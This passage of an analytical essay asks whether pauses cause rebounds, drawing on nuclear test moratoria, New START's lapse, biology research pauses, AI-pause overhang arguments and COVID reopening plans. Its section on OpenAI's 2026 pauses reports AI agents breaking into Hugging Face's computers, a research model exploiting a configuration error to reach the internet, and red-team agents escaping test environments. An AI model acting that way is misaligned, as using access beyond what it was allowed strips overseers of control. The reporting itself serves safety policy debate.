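The United States was less ready. It tested underground within two weeks, but did not begin its large Pacific series until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet resumption. President Kennedy said that a free society could not keep its best scientists working on an experiment that might never happen, or large laboratories on permanent standby. This resembles Heninger's point about talent, but it applied only to the United States.

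The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, keeps a tally of tests by year:

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 18 | 6 | 0 | 24 |
| 1956 | 18 | 9 | 6 | 33 |
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 | 55 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 | 69 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 | 177 |
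| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 47 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 | 2 | 56 |

The 177 tests in 1962 were far more than in any earlier year, and no later year has matched that number. Whether the moratorium raised the total number of tests depends on the baseline. The three countries carried out 246 tests from 1959 to 1962, or about 62 a year. If they would otherwise have continued at the 1958 rate of 116 a year, the moratorium prevented 218 tests, but if they would have kept to their 1955–1958 average of 57 a year, it added 18.

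The 1958 rate is a poor baseline because the approaching moratorium inflated it, and the 1955–1958 average is poor because testing was growing quickly. Another possible baseline is 1964–1969, when the same three countries averaged 62 tests a year, about the same as their rate across the moratorium and its aftermath. Those later tests took place underground and under a treaty, so the match may be a coincidence. The best guess is that the moratorium delayed tests and prevented few.

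The result is worse when measured by radioactive fallout, which depends mainly on the explosive power of atmospheric tests. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation estimates that power at about 57 megatons in 1958, 87 in 1961 and 170 in 1962. Tests in 1961 and 1962 together released about 257 megatons, more than all earlier atmospheric tests combined. Four years of testing at the 1958 level, from 1959 to 1962, would have released about 228 megatons. By this measure, there was an excess rebound in both peak and cumulative harm.

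The moratorium probably did not cause the whole surge in testing. The 50-megaton bomb supplied a fifth of the 257 megatons, and Khrushchev wanted it as a display of strength during the Berlin crisis, which would have happened without the moratorium. But the backlog of designs left untested during the moratorium let Soviet scientists test almost daily, and the shock of the Soviet series helped drive the American one. The surge ended when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, which moved their tests underground.

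Soviet nuclear testing did not surge after a later moratorium. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same, but it refused and kept testing. The Soviet Union resumed in February 1987 and carried out 23 tests that year, compared with 27 in 1984, its last full year before the pause. The count fell to 16 in 1988 and 7 in 1989. Soviet laboratories had again had time to prepare, but this time relations with the United States were improving. The 1961 surge resulted from political hostility as well as readiness to resume testing.

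### Stored warheads after New START

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 800 launchers including those not deployed. The treaty did not require either country to destroy warheads, so many of those removed from missiles went into storage. It expired on 5 February 2026.

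*Uploading* means putting stored warheads back on existing missiles. A long-range missile can carry several warheads on a platform at its tip, each inside a cone that protects it as it falls through the atmosphere. Both countries stayed within the limit partly by leaving places on these platforms empty. To upload, technicians open the missile's nose and fill the empty places. Unlike re-alerting, uploading mostly adds warheads to missiles that crews could already launch within minutes.

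How quickly a country can add warheads depends on the type of weapon. About half of the 400 American land-based missiles could carry three warheads each instead of one, according to *The Aftermath*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, which tracks nuclear arsenals. Missiles on American submarines carry four or five warheads on average and have room for eight, but each submarine has to come into port to load more. If every submarine missile were full, commanders also could not fire a small number of warheads, so the federation expects a smaller increase. Russia's main land-based missile, the Yars, can carry up to six warheads and usually carries three or four, according to The Insider.

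| Weapons | Extra US warheads | Extra Russian warheads | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 | Up to several years |
| Submarine missiles | 400–500, or 800–900 at most | 200–300 | Many months |
| Bombers | Up to 800 available | Hundreds | Hours to weeks |

Bombers are the quickest to load, but the lapse of New START changed little for them because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many weapons it carried.

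*Life after New START*, a commentary published on a site about Russian nuclear forces, estimates that uploading stored warheads could raise the number of deployed American warheads from 1,550 to about 3,500. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, put Russia's possible increase at up to 60%. That estimate dates from 2023 and now looks high, because by their count Russia has about 1,796 strategic warheads deployed and 810 in storage, enough for an increase of 45%. To go further, it would have to restore retired warheads or build new ones.

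So far both governments have talked about expanding their arsenals more than they have done it. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, without inspections. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators, urged senators to accept. She argued, in remarks quoted by The War Zone, that an extra year would let the United States prepare for China's growing arsenal without facing a "rapid upload campaign" by Russia. CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires* reports that a retired head of US Strategic Command and a former Trump adviser disagreed. In effect, Gottemoeller was proposing that the United States use the pause to prepare for its end.

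President Trump rejected the offer and called for a better treaty. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When asked whether the United States and Russia had agreed to keep to the old terms, the White House spokeswoman said "Not to my knowledge" (Tandon, 2026, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*). Russia said it was no longer bound by the limits but intended to stay within them, and will reconsider in 2027.

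The US Air Force announced that it could add warheads to its land-based missiles if ordered, and could restore nuclear weapons to its whole B-52 fleet, according to Kommersant's *США готовы установить дополнительные ядерные боеголовки на ракеты Minuteman III*. Of the 76 B-52s, 30 carry only conventional weapons. On 3 March the Air Force launched a land-based missile with more than one unarmed warhead cone, Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says* reports. It had flown such a test in November 2024, so the March launch was not evidence of a new policy. Also in March, the administration announced a review of nuclear policy whose main themes include a larger and more varied arsenal, according to Adevărul's *Arsenalul nuclear al SUA, din nou în discuție*, which summarises an article in *Foreign Affairs*.

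Evidence of actual loading is limited. In February, Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the US Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. This would require reopening the four launch tubes on each submarine that the Navy had sealed to comply with the treaty. But *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (Howard, 2026), an article by a US Navy officer published in October, still counts 20 working tubes per submarine, the number under the treaty. The Semafor report may describe preparations or a small first step.

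Russia's deployed arsenal was growing before New START lapsed. SIPRI's figures, reported in Tiền Phong's *Nga mở rộng kho vũ khí hạt nhân*, show 1,588 deployed warheads in 2022, 1,718 in 2025 and 1,796 in January 2026, while the American number stayed at about 1,770. These totals exceed the treaty's limit of 1,550 largely because they include weapons stored at bomber bases. Attributing all of Russia's growth between 2022 and 2027 to the lapse would overstate its effect by at least 208 warheads.

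In November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date for it and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

For an excess rebound, deployed arsenals would have to grow larger than they would have been without New START. The previous treaty in force, signed in Moscow in 2002, allowed each country 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads, and the United States had already reduced its number to about 1,970 by the end of 2009. Adding a few hundred warheads on each side would therefore roughly restore the earlier levels. A full upload to 3,500 would far exceed them, but the Federation of American Scientists considers that highly unlikely.

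The treaty's lapse also leaves each side with less information. A researcher told NPR (*For the first time in decades*, 2026) that the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about the movement of their weapons over 15 years. Russia stopped sending them in 2023, three years before the treaty expired. Planners who cannot monitor the other side's arsenal tend to assume the worst, so each side may add warheads to its missiles in response to an increase it only suspects.

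### Two pauses in biology

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy this *recombinant DNA* in bacteria. Some feared that the altered bacteria might spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. In July 1974 a US National Academy of Sciences committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to voluntarily put off experiments with toxin genes, new combinations of antibiotic resistance and the DNA of animal viruses. The letter also urged caution with other animal DNA. This request was narrower than the temporary ban on all recombinant DNA work that AI Impacts describes.

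About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the halt with graded precautions. Experiments that seemed riskier needed stronger laboratory containment, and a few remained off limits. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into rules for the research it funded. Scientists then tested one of the original fears by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria in a high-security laboratory in Maryland. The bacteria infected mice far less readily than the virus itself did. From 1978 the NIH relaxed the rules in stages.

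Recombinant DNA research grew quickly after the pause. A Californian team made a human hormone in bacteria in 1977, and American regulators approved human insulin made this way in 1982. This growth does not look like a rebound caused by the pause, which lasted seven months and covered only some experiments. The field was also so new that it had no earlier trend to return to. Tools improved, as chemists found more enzymes for cutting DNA and in 1977 published much faster ways of reading it, but the work resumed only as fast as the containment rules allowed. Those rules made the feared accidents less likely, if they were possible at all, and no outbreak has been traced to the paused experiments.

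*Gain-of-function* research gives an organism new abilities. In the disputed cases, it makes a virus more dangerous or easier to catch so that scientists can study how it might evolve. In January 2012 influenza researchers agreed to stop such work on bird flu for 60 days, then extended the pause and resumed a year later. In October 2014, after a series of accidents in American government laboratories, the White House halted new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better able to spread through the air between mammals. It asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The halt affected about twenty projects, and the NIH later let roughly half of them continue.

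During the three-year halt, the government commissioned a study of risks and benefits and wrote a review procedure. When the NIH lifted the halt in December 2017, a panel of officials had to examine any proposal for research likely to create a more dangerous pandemic virus before the NIH could fund it. By early 2019 the panel had approved two influenza projects, both by groups whose earlier work had prompted the 2012 pause. DNA synthesis became cheaper over the same period, but this did not produce a burst of experiments because each experiment still needed approval.

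The pause in American federal funding for these experiments from 2014 to 2017 probably prevented some risk of a laboratory accident rather than deferring it. That danger is mostly a state risk, meaning it builds up for as long as the work continues, and nobody later ran three years' worth of experiments at once to make up for the missed ones. The size of the reduction is uncertain because researchers with other funds could continue, and no register counts their work worldwide.

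In 2024 the Biden administration published a stricter policy on dangerous pathogens, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before it took effect, President Trump signed an order that replaced it with another pause. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and countries with weak oversight, and suspended it elsewhere until the government had new rules. It covered more pathogens than the 2014 halt, and the NIH soon suspended dozens of projects. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to write the new rules, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without them, and the pause continued.

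## The overhang argument against pausing AI development

Heninger found hardly any technology that surged after an imposed pause. Critics of an AI pause expect AI to be an exception because developers can buy the main inputs in bulk. A company that may not train a larger model this year can still buy chips and improve its methods, then train a far larger model after the pause than it would otherwise have tried next.

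### Two meanings of overhang

AI researchers use "overhang" in two senses. In the first, used in AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone first develops the software. The developer could then run many copies almost at once. If the software came before cheap hardware, the first powerful system would be expensive to run and therefore rare.

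This kind of overhang arises because training a model takes far more chips than running a copy of it. According to a reader's comment on another AI Impacts essay, training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 10,000 chips, and running one copy takes about 8. On those rough figures, the chips that trained GPT-4 could run 1,250 copies of it. This can happen without a pause, but a pause could add to the overhang if companies kept building data centres while no new system arrived to use them.

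The argument against pausing AI relies on the other sense, pent-up capability. Zach Stein-Perlman, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, says there is an overhang to the extent that leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and had permission. He suggests measuring it by how much they could increase *training compute*, the total amount of calculation that goes into training a model. The argument has four premises:

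1. Chips, algorithms and money keep accumulating during a pause.
2. The pause ends abruptly.
3. Developers can quickly turn the accumulated inputs into more capable systems.
4. Fast catch-up is more dangerous than steady growth would have been.

The claim is one of excess rebound in speed, not in peak.

### Do the inputs keep growing?

How much AI development would rebound after a pause depends on what the pause covers. Regulators could most easily enforce a cap on only the largest training runs, because small ones are hard to detect. Under such a cap, researchers would keep improving algorithms with smaller models, and companies would keep selling their existing models. A pause on all AI research would stop work on algorithms and remove much of the reason to invest, leaving little besides better chips to drive a rebound.

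Some opponents of the argument think that even a narrow cap would slow the growth of inputs for the reasons Heninger gives, since AI developers are among the chipmakers' largest customers. They point out that chips ran short during the AI boom, which suggests that manufacturers were cautious even when demand was high. Defenders reply that nobody can build chip factories much faster, and that existing models would need more chips every year as more people used them.

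Defenders of the overhang argument have the better case when the pause is a narrow cap lasting a year or two. Invesco's *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, an asset manager's commentary on the 2026 calls for a slowdown, predicts that demand for computing will keep growing even if the most advanced models improve more slowly, because falling costs will attract more users. Factories and data centres also take years to build, so those already under construction would open during the pause. The argument is weaker against a ten-year pause, because existing orders would run out and students would choose other careers.

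### A two-year pause in numbers

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, has estimated that the training compute of the largest language models grows about fivefold a year. Each year, better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to about a third, and a dollar buys roughly 35% more computation. These are averages over several years, and the rates for 2026 could be higher.

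*Effective compute*, a rough stand-in for capability, is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Without a pause, training compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, so effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or 225-fold in two years. Training compute alone grows 25-fold in two years. Cheaper computation accounts for a factor of only about 1.8 (1.35 × 1.35), and the remaining factor of about 14 comes mostly from spending more and running the chips for longer.

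For a two-year pause, the table shows how much effective compute the most advanced model gains while it lasts, how much more developers could add at once when it ends, and how far they would still be behind the baseline without a pause.

| What the pause stops | Growth during the pause | Growth available at the end | Equivalent in normal progress | Still behind the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
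| Models above a fixed capability | None | 225-fold | 24 months | 0 |
| Larger training runs | 9-fold | 25-fold | 14 months | 0 |
| All AI research, while companies keep adding chips | None | 25-fold | 14 months | 10 months |
| All AI research and all growth in spending | None | 1.8-fold | Under 3 months | 21 months |

A cap on the size of training runs allows some progress, because companies can still use better algorithms in models of the permitted size. A ceiling on capability blocks all progress beyond it, so it leaves the largest overhang if research continues while it is in place. Stopping both research and spending leaves almost no overhang, so development resumes with little rebound.

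The size of the overhang depends more on the scope of the pause than on growth rates. Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress is one doubling every 5 to 14 months. Across that range, a cap on larger runs produces an overhang of 12 to 18 months of progress. If the cap also halved the growth rate of spending, the overhang would fall from 14 months to about 8. By contrast, the overhang ranges from under 3 months to 24 depending on what is paused.

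The table does not show how quickly developers could use what they had accumulated. Suppose a cap on larger runs leaves an overhang of 14 months. To catch up within a year, developers would have to make 26 months of progress in 12, about twice the normal pace. Catching up within three months would take nearly six times the normal pace. If they had to go through every intermediate step at the usual speed, they would never catch up.

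### How a pause ends

If a restriction is stable and nobody can evade it, the overhang is harmless, because nobody can use it. But Stein-Perlman notes that a cap could end suddenly if it expired without renewal, a court struck it down, or a government repealed it after a change of opinion or an alarming advance by a rival country. He considers a sudden end plausible but far from inevitable, and a government could also raise the cap in steps. He also warns that a cap erodes the leaders' advantage, because weaker companies can catch up to the permitted level. When the cap ended, more companies would start from the same point, and each would have more reason to hurry.

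A pause is most likely to end suddenly if only one country adopts it. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. A two-year American pause would erase that lead if Chinese companies kept their pace, and a government that saw itself falling behind would probably drop the pause at once.

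But Chinese companies may also slow down if American companies do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are about 6–7 months behind and would be 13–14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. They learn from the outputs of American models, from published research and from methods that American companies have already shown to work, so an American slowdown would leave them less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down and keep its lead more easily than many people think. That conclusion covers limits on companies' computing power or on AI-assisted research, and longer waits before release, but not a complete two-year halt, during which Chinese companies could finish copying and move ahead.

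### From inputs to capability

Stein-Perlman compares two simple models of AI progress after a pause. In the first, capability depends on the inputs available, so it catches up fully. In the second, capability depends on the work done, so progress resumes without catching up. He thinks the truth lies between the two but does not know where.

Developers might not fully catch up after a pause, partly because they learn from each training run. A run ten times larger than any before goes better if the company has already done one of intermediate size. Many improvements also depend on earlier ones, so more money can't make researchers discover them all at once.

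Better models also speed up AI progress by helping programmers and researchers work faster and by bringing in revenue, investment, talent and data. A paused company goes without these benefits, so Stein-Perlman concludes that full catch-up is less realistic.

That is right for the length of the pause, but the same loops could speed up the recovery. Once developers had trained a better model, they could use it to design the next one, and human researchers would limit progress less than they did when models could do little research. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with AI help as they would without it. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub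 Pachocki, credits the speed-up of 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and less to automation. He also thinks AI could help find better ways to train models as early as 2027. If he is right, fast catch-up will be easier after a pause that begins in 2028 than after one that begins now.

### Is fast catch-up more dangerous?

There are good reasons to think that the risk from AI rises more than proportionally with the speed of progress. Safety researchers can study the faults of powerful models only once those models exist, and auditors, regulators and employers need time to adjust to each generation. Stein-Perlman thinks time is most useful shortly before dangerous models arrive, when existing models most resemble them. A jump through those last stages would leave less of that time.

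Suppose developers would reach a dangerous level of capability in three years without a pause. If they pause for two years and then catch up completely in one, they reach that level on the same date, but safety researchers get one year of work with successively stronger models instead of three. The pause is then worthwhile only if researchers achieve more in two years with the old models than they would have in two years with improving ones. If developers instead need two years after the pause to reach the dangerous level, they get there a year later than they would have without it, and safety researchers still have two years with stronger models.

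The amount of research time lost therefore depends on how quickly developers use up the overhang. Many people who worry about AI expect the last stretch before superhuman systems to be short even without a pause, perhaps two years. On that view, a pause would take away much research time only if developers could work through the overhang within months. For a pause to make things worse, its harms would also have to outweigh its most direct benefit, which is that dangerous systems cannot arrive while it holds. That benefit would be large for a two-year pause if such systems would otherwise have arrived within those two years.

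If only releases were halted, companies would continue to train and learn from stronger models. Their capabilities would not jump when the halt ended, but the public would receive several months of progress at once. Safety researchers could use the new models in the meantime if the companies gave them access. Schools, employers and regulators would have less time to adapt.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

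In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. Companies use it after *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns from a huge body of text.

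The pause was narrower than the headlines suggested. The largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold, but smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some work and Anthropic was slowing some releases, but neither was stopping.

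OpenAI lifted the pause in stages. Engineers first restored a restricted way for models to run code and then decided for each project whether it could safely resume. The company restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place, and was still holding back some small experimental runs on 1 September (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

Six days after the restart, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes as the product of its largest training run to date. The large run that OpenAI had restarted was for later versions of Astra, so the timing of this release is not evidence of a surge. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in August that the hold would affect more distant releases and not the next model, according to the Chinese business report *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘,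 2026). The company has not published any measure of how fast its models improved before and after the pause.

Some of the slowdown is permanent. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. That increase is small next to fivefold annual growth, but OpenAI did not use this extra computing power before the pause.

The restarted run had been going for only about three weeks when OpenAI stopped again. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it kept some agents running to attack its own defences. These agents escaped from their test environments and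 reached the internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in an earlier review. They have not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI postponed a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. On 17 November, less than seven weeks after training resumed, it released GPT-6.2 Astra and the related GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). The release could reflect catch-up or ordinary progress on work that was already well advanced. A week later, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased models were harder to control than earlier ones, and that the companies were discussing whether to stop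 training even more advanced versions. Neither company has announced that it will stop.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei says the delay is meant to give the company time to better protect the model against theft and improve its *alignment*, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

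Research at smaller scale continues, and Amodei expects it to make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and is moving more than a hundred others. Those transfers may slow the company for longer than the delay, because fewer people will be working on capabilities when pretraining begins.

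Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, expects far more catch-up than Amodei does. In his group's model, the median resulting delay to dangerous capabilities is only 2–3 days, which would mean Anthropic recovers about 95% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the 2–3 day estimate is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

He expects a larger effect from another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. If developers kept to that wait as AI took over more of their research, then in his model the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and that of nearly all office work about four weeks later. The wait has a larger effect than a late training run because it makes researchers work with older tools each time, while a late run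 leaves them and their AI tools at work. The model's uncertainty is very wide, and nobody can yet test these figures.

Outsiders can't check the six-week delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic will decide when the model is ready. The company did tell investors in its October stock-market prospectus that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic still released two new models on 9 November. A commenter on the forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asks whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks refining the results anyway. Pretraining of the next model has not begun, so the pace after the pause is unknown.

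These pauses are weak evidence about the effects of a long, general pause. Each lasted days or weeks at a single company, while its competitors and suppliers carried on. At the growth rates in the two-year example, effective compute grows by about 9% in 11 days and 37% in six weeks. Even if a company caught up completely after 11 days, outsiders couldn't distinguish the 9% jump from the normal difference between successive models. The pauses were also too short to affect chip orders, investment or career choices, which would determine the size of the overhang after two years.

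### Pausing and pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to IFP, a Washington think tank. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wanted the ability to slow down and did not ask for an immediate halt. IFP found good evidence that companies are getting close to automating AI research, but was much less certain how far this would speed up progress.

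People who prefer pacing to pausing often worry about what happens when a pause ends. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Anton Leicht (2026) writes that halting AI and later resuming "in a worse position" seems like a blunder. Pacing instead means adjusting the speed of development as institutions become better or worse able to cope. In the two-year example, a permanently slower pace would have no end date at which a backlog could be released. It could still leave an overhang if a later government abandoned it.

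Amodei takes a similar position. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed independent evaluators inside companies, a pace governed jointly by industry and democratic governments, and cooperation with China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. It proposes a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. The rule is designed to keep the overhang small, since repealing it would release at most about three months' worth of better research tools.

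In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that the objection about authoritarian states applies to a pause by one country or company. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that included everyone. Amodei's answer also matters for the overhang argument, because a pause that includes every major developer is less likely to end in a panic over a rival.

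Lifland and his colleagues would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, they would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. They therefore reject the overhang argument's premise that a pause would end abruptly, but their plan requires a government to go slowly just after its attempt at cooperation has failed.

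Pachocki suggested in November that developers agree on a shared limit to capability until they can monitor their models better. In the two-year example, such a limit leaves the largest overhang, because companies could keep improving chips and algorithms under it. Actual progress would probably be slower, since they could not test their ideas in more capable models. The limit would also be hard to define. One of his proposed measures is how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but each company uses different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing that score.

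Opponents of the letter want AI to go fast, but thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thinks most of them imagine much slower progress than the signatories fear. If those opponents are right about the speed, two years of progress would be modest, and so would the overhang. The overhang argument is therefore strongest for people who expect AI to automate its own development soon, who also have the most reason to want a slowdown.

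In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of computing power that a company may spend on making its models more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from 64% to 19%, and most of the difference goes to serving customers. The company keeps its chips running, so if the cap ended, it could more than triple the computing power for this research within days. They estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough and that governments should use it to set up something more durable.

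## Conditions for ending a slowing measure safely

If governments capped the computing power that AI companies may use for research and later dropped the cap, the companies could scale that research back up within days. Missile crews can re-alert within hours, whereas a large outbreak of an endemic infection takes months to build. How bad these rebounds become depends partly on the situation on the day the measure ends. An *exit condition* is something that must be true by that day to prevent an excess rebound. Four are worth testing:

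1. *The latent stock is gone, or people have protection from it.* This limits the peak and the cumulative harm.
2. *The release is slow compared with people's ability to respond.* This limits the speed.
3. *Nobody gains by moving first.* This limits the peak risk while rivals hurry to resume.
4. *Governments can reimpose the measure in time.* This limits how long a rebound lasts, and so its cumulative harm.

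Eliminating the hazard can be enough to make it safe to end a slowing measure. After 1991 the United States destroyed the silos of the Minuteman II missiles it had taken off alert, so it no longer mattered how fast crews could re-alert them. But technicians can still put the warheads it stored under New START back on missiles.

### Australia's vaccination thresholds

In a new epidemic, the number of susceptible people falls only through infection or vaccination. Kantner and Koprucki calculated the best way for a country to end its restrictions if no vaccine ever arrives. In their solution, the government imposes a strict lockdown, then holds the number of cases roughly constant for a long time, and tightens the rules slightly before lifting them. When the rules are lifted, the susceptible share of the population must be just below 1/R0.

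Their model uses an R0 of 2.7, so about 63% of Germans, or 52 million people, would have to catch the virus to reach herd immunity. About 2.2% of infected people in the model need intensive care, for 7.5 days each, so 30,000 beds would be full for at least nine months. They call this path "a tightrope walk" because relaxing restrictions slightly too much sets off a new outbreak.

Vaccination offers a better way to end restrictions, as the different COVID-19 outcomes in New Zealand and Hong Kong in 2022 suggest. Australia, which had also kept the virus largely out, made vaccination a formal condition for reopening.

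National and state leaders agreed to the Australian Government's *National Plan to transition Australia’s National COVID-19 Response* (2021) on 6 August 2021. Under the plan, a state would stop trying to suppress every outbreak once about 70% of people aged 16 and over had received two doses, both nationally and in that state. Lockdowns would then be "less likely but possible". At 80%, the state would use only "highly targeted lockdowns". International borders would open in the last phase, which had no vaccination threshold.

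The modelling behind these numbers is in Conway, Walker and colleagues (2023), *COVID-19 vaccine coverage targets to inform reopening plans in a low incidence setting*. They found that at least 60% coverage was needed to keep the health effects manageable, and officials chose 70% after also weighing the economic cost of further lockdowns. If a state reached 70% with only tens or hundreds of infections, vaccination would keep pace with the epidemic. Starting with thousands would lead to a higher peak and more infections in total, because many people would be infected before they were vaccinated. At 80% coverage, the starting number of infections made little difference. Conway and colleagues therefore proposed that states with thousands of infections keep stay-at-home orders and limits on gatherings until they reached 80%.

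Neither vaccination threshold removed the latent stock of people who could still be infected. In the model, each person with the Delta variant would infect an average of 6.3 others under light restrictions if nobody were immune and no contacts were traced. Stopping the spread through immunity alone would require 1 − 1/6.3, or 84%, of the whole population to be immune. People over 16 made up about 80% of Australians, so vaccinating 80% of them would cover only about 64% of the population, and the vaccines did not block every infection. The thresholds mainly protected people against severe illness.

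When the plan appeared, Wood, Duckett and Crowley called its reopening threshold low in *National Cabinet’s plan out of COVID is not good enough* and asked how the government would speed up vaccination. *Public Health Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic in Australia* adds that officials counted people towards the threshold on the day of their second dose, although the modellers had assumed that full protection took another two weeks. If coverage rises by one percentage point a day, only 56% of people have that protection on the day the count reaches 70%.

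The Netherlands made a similar mistake that summer when it let young people into nightclubs immediately after a single dose of the Janssen vaccine. Weekly cases rose about sixfold in one week.

New South Wales ended its lockdown for vaccinated people on 11 October, after vaccination coverage passed 70%, and cases there kept falling. Victoria followed later that month with far more infections, the situation the modellers had warned about. It reached 80% coverage about a week later, so the dangerous period was short.

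Omicron then arrived, and Australia recorded several times as many cases in January 2022 as in the previous two years combined. By the end of 2022, between 12,000 and 17,000 Australians had died of COVID-19, depending on whether the count includes people who had the virus but died of something else. That is roughly 450 to 650 deaths per million people, compared with about 3,000 in Britain. The wave was very fast, but there is no sign of an excess rebound in deaths.

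### England's five-week steps

England relied more on a slow release. In February 2021, when about one person in 115 was infected, the UK Government, in *COVID-19 Response − Spring 2021* (2021), divided the end of the lockdown into four steps. Before each step, ministers would ask whether:

- the vaccination programme was still going well
- vaccines were reducing hospital admissions and deaths
- infections threatened to overwhelm hospitals
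- new variants had fundamentally changed the risk.

Steps would be at least five weeks apart, because each step's effects would take about four weeks to appear in the data and the public would get a week's notice of the next. Ministers promised to follow "data rather than dates", but also published the earliest possible date for each step.

| Step | Main change | Earliest date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
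| 1 | Schools reopen, then small groups may meet outdoors | 8 and 29 March | As planned |
| 2 | Shops and outdoor restaurants reopen | 12 April | As planned |
| 3 | Indoor restaurants reopen, small groups may meet indoors | 17 May | As planned |
| 4 | Legal limits on social contact end | 21 June | 19 July |

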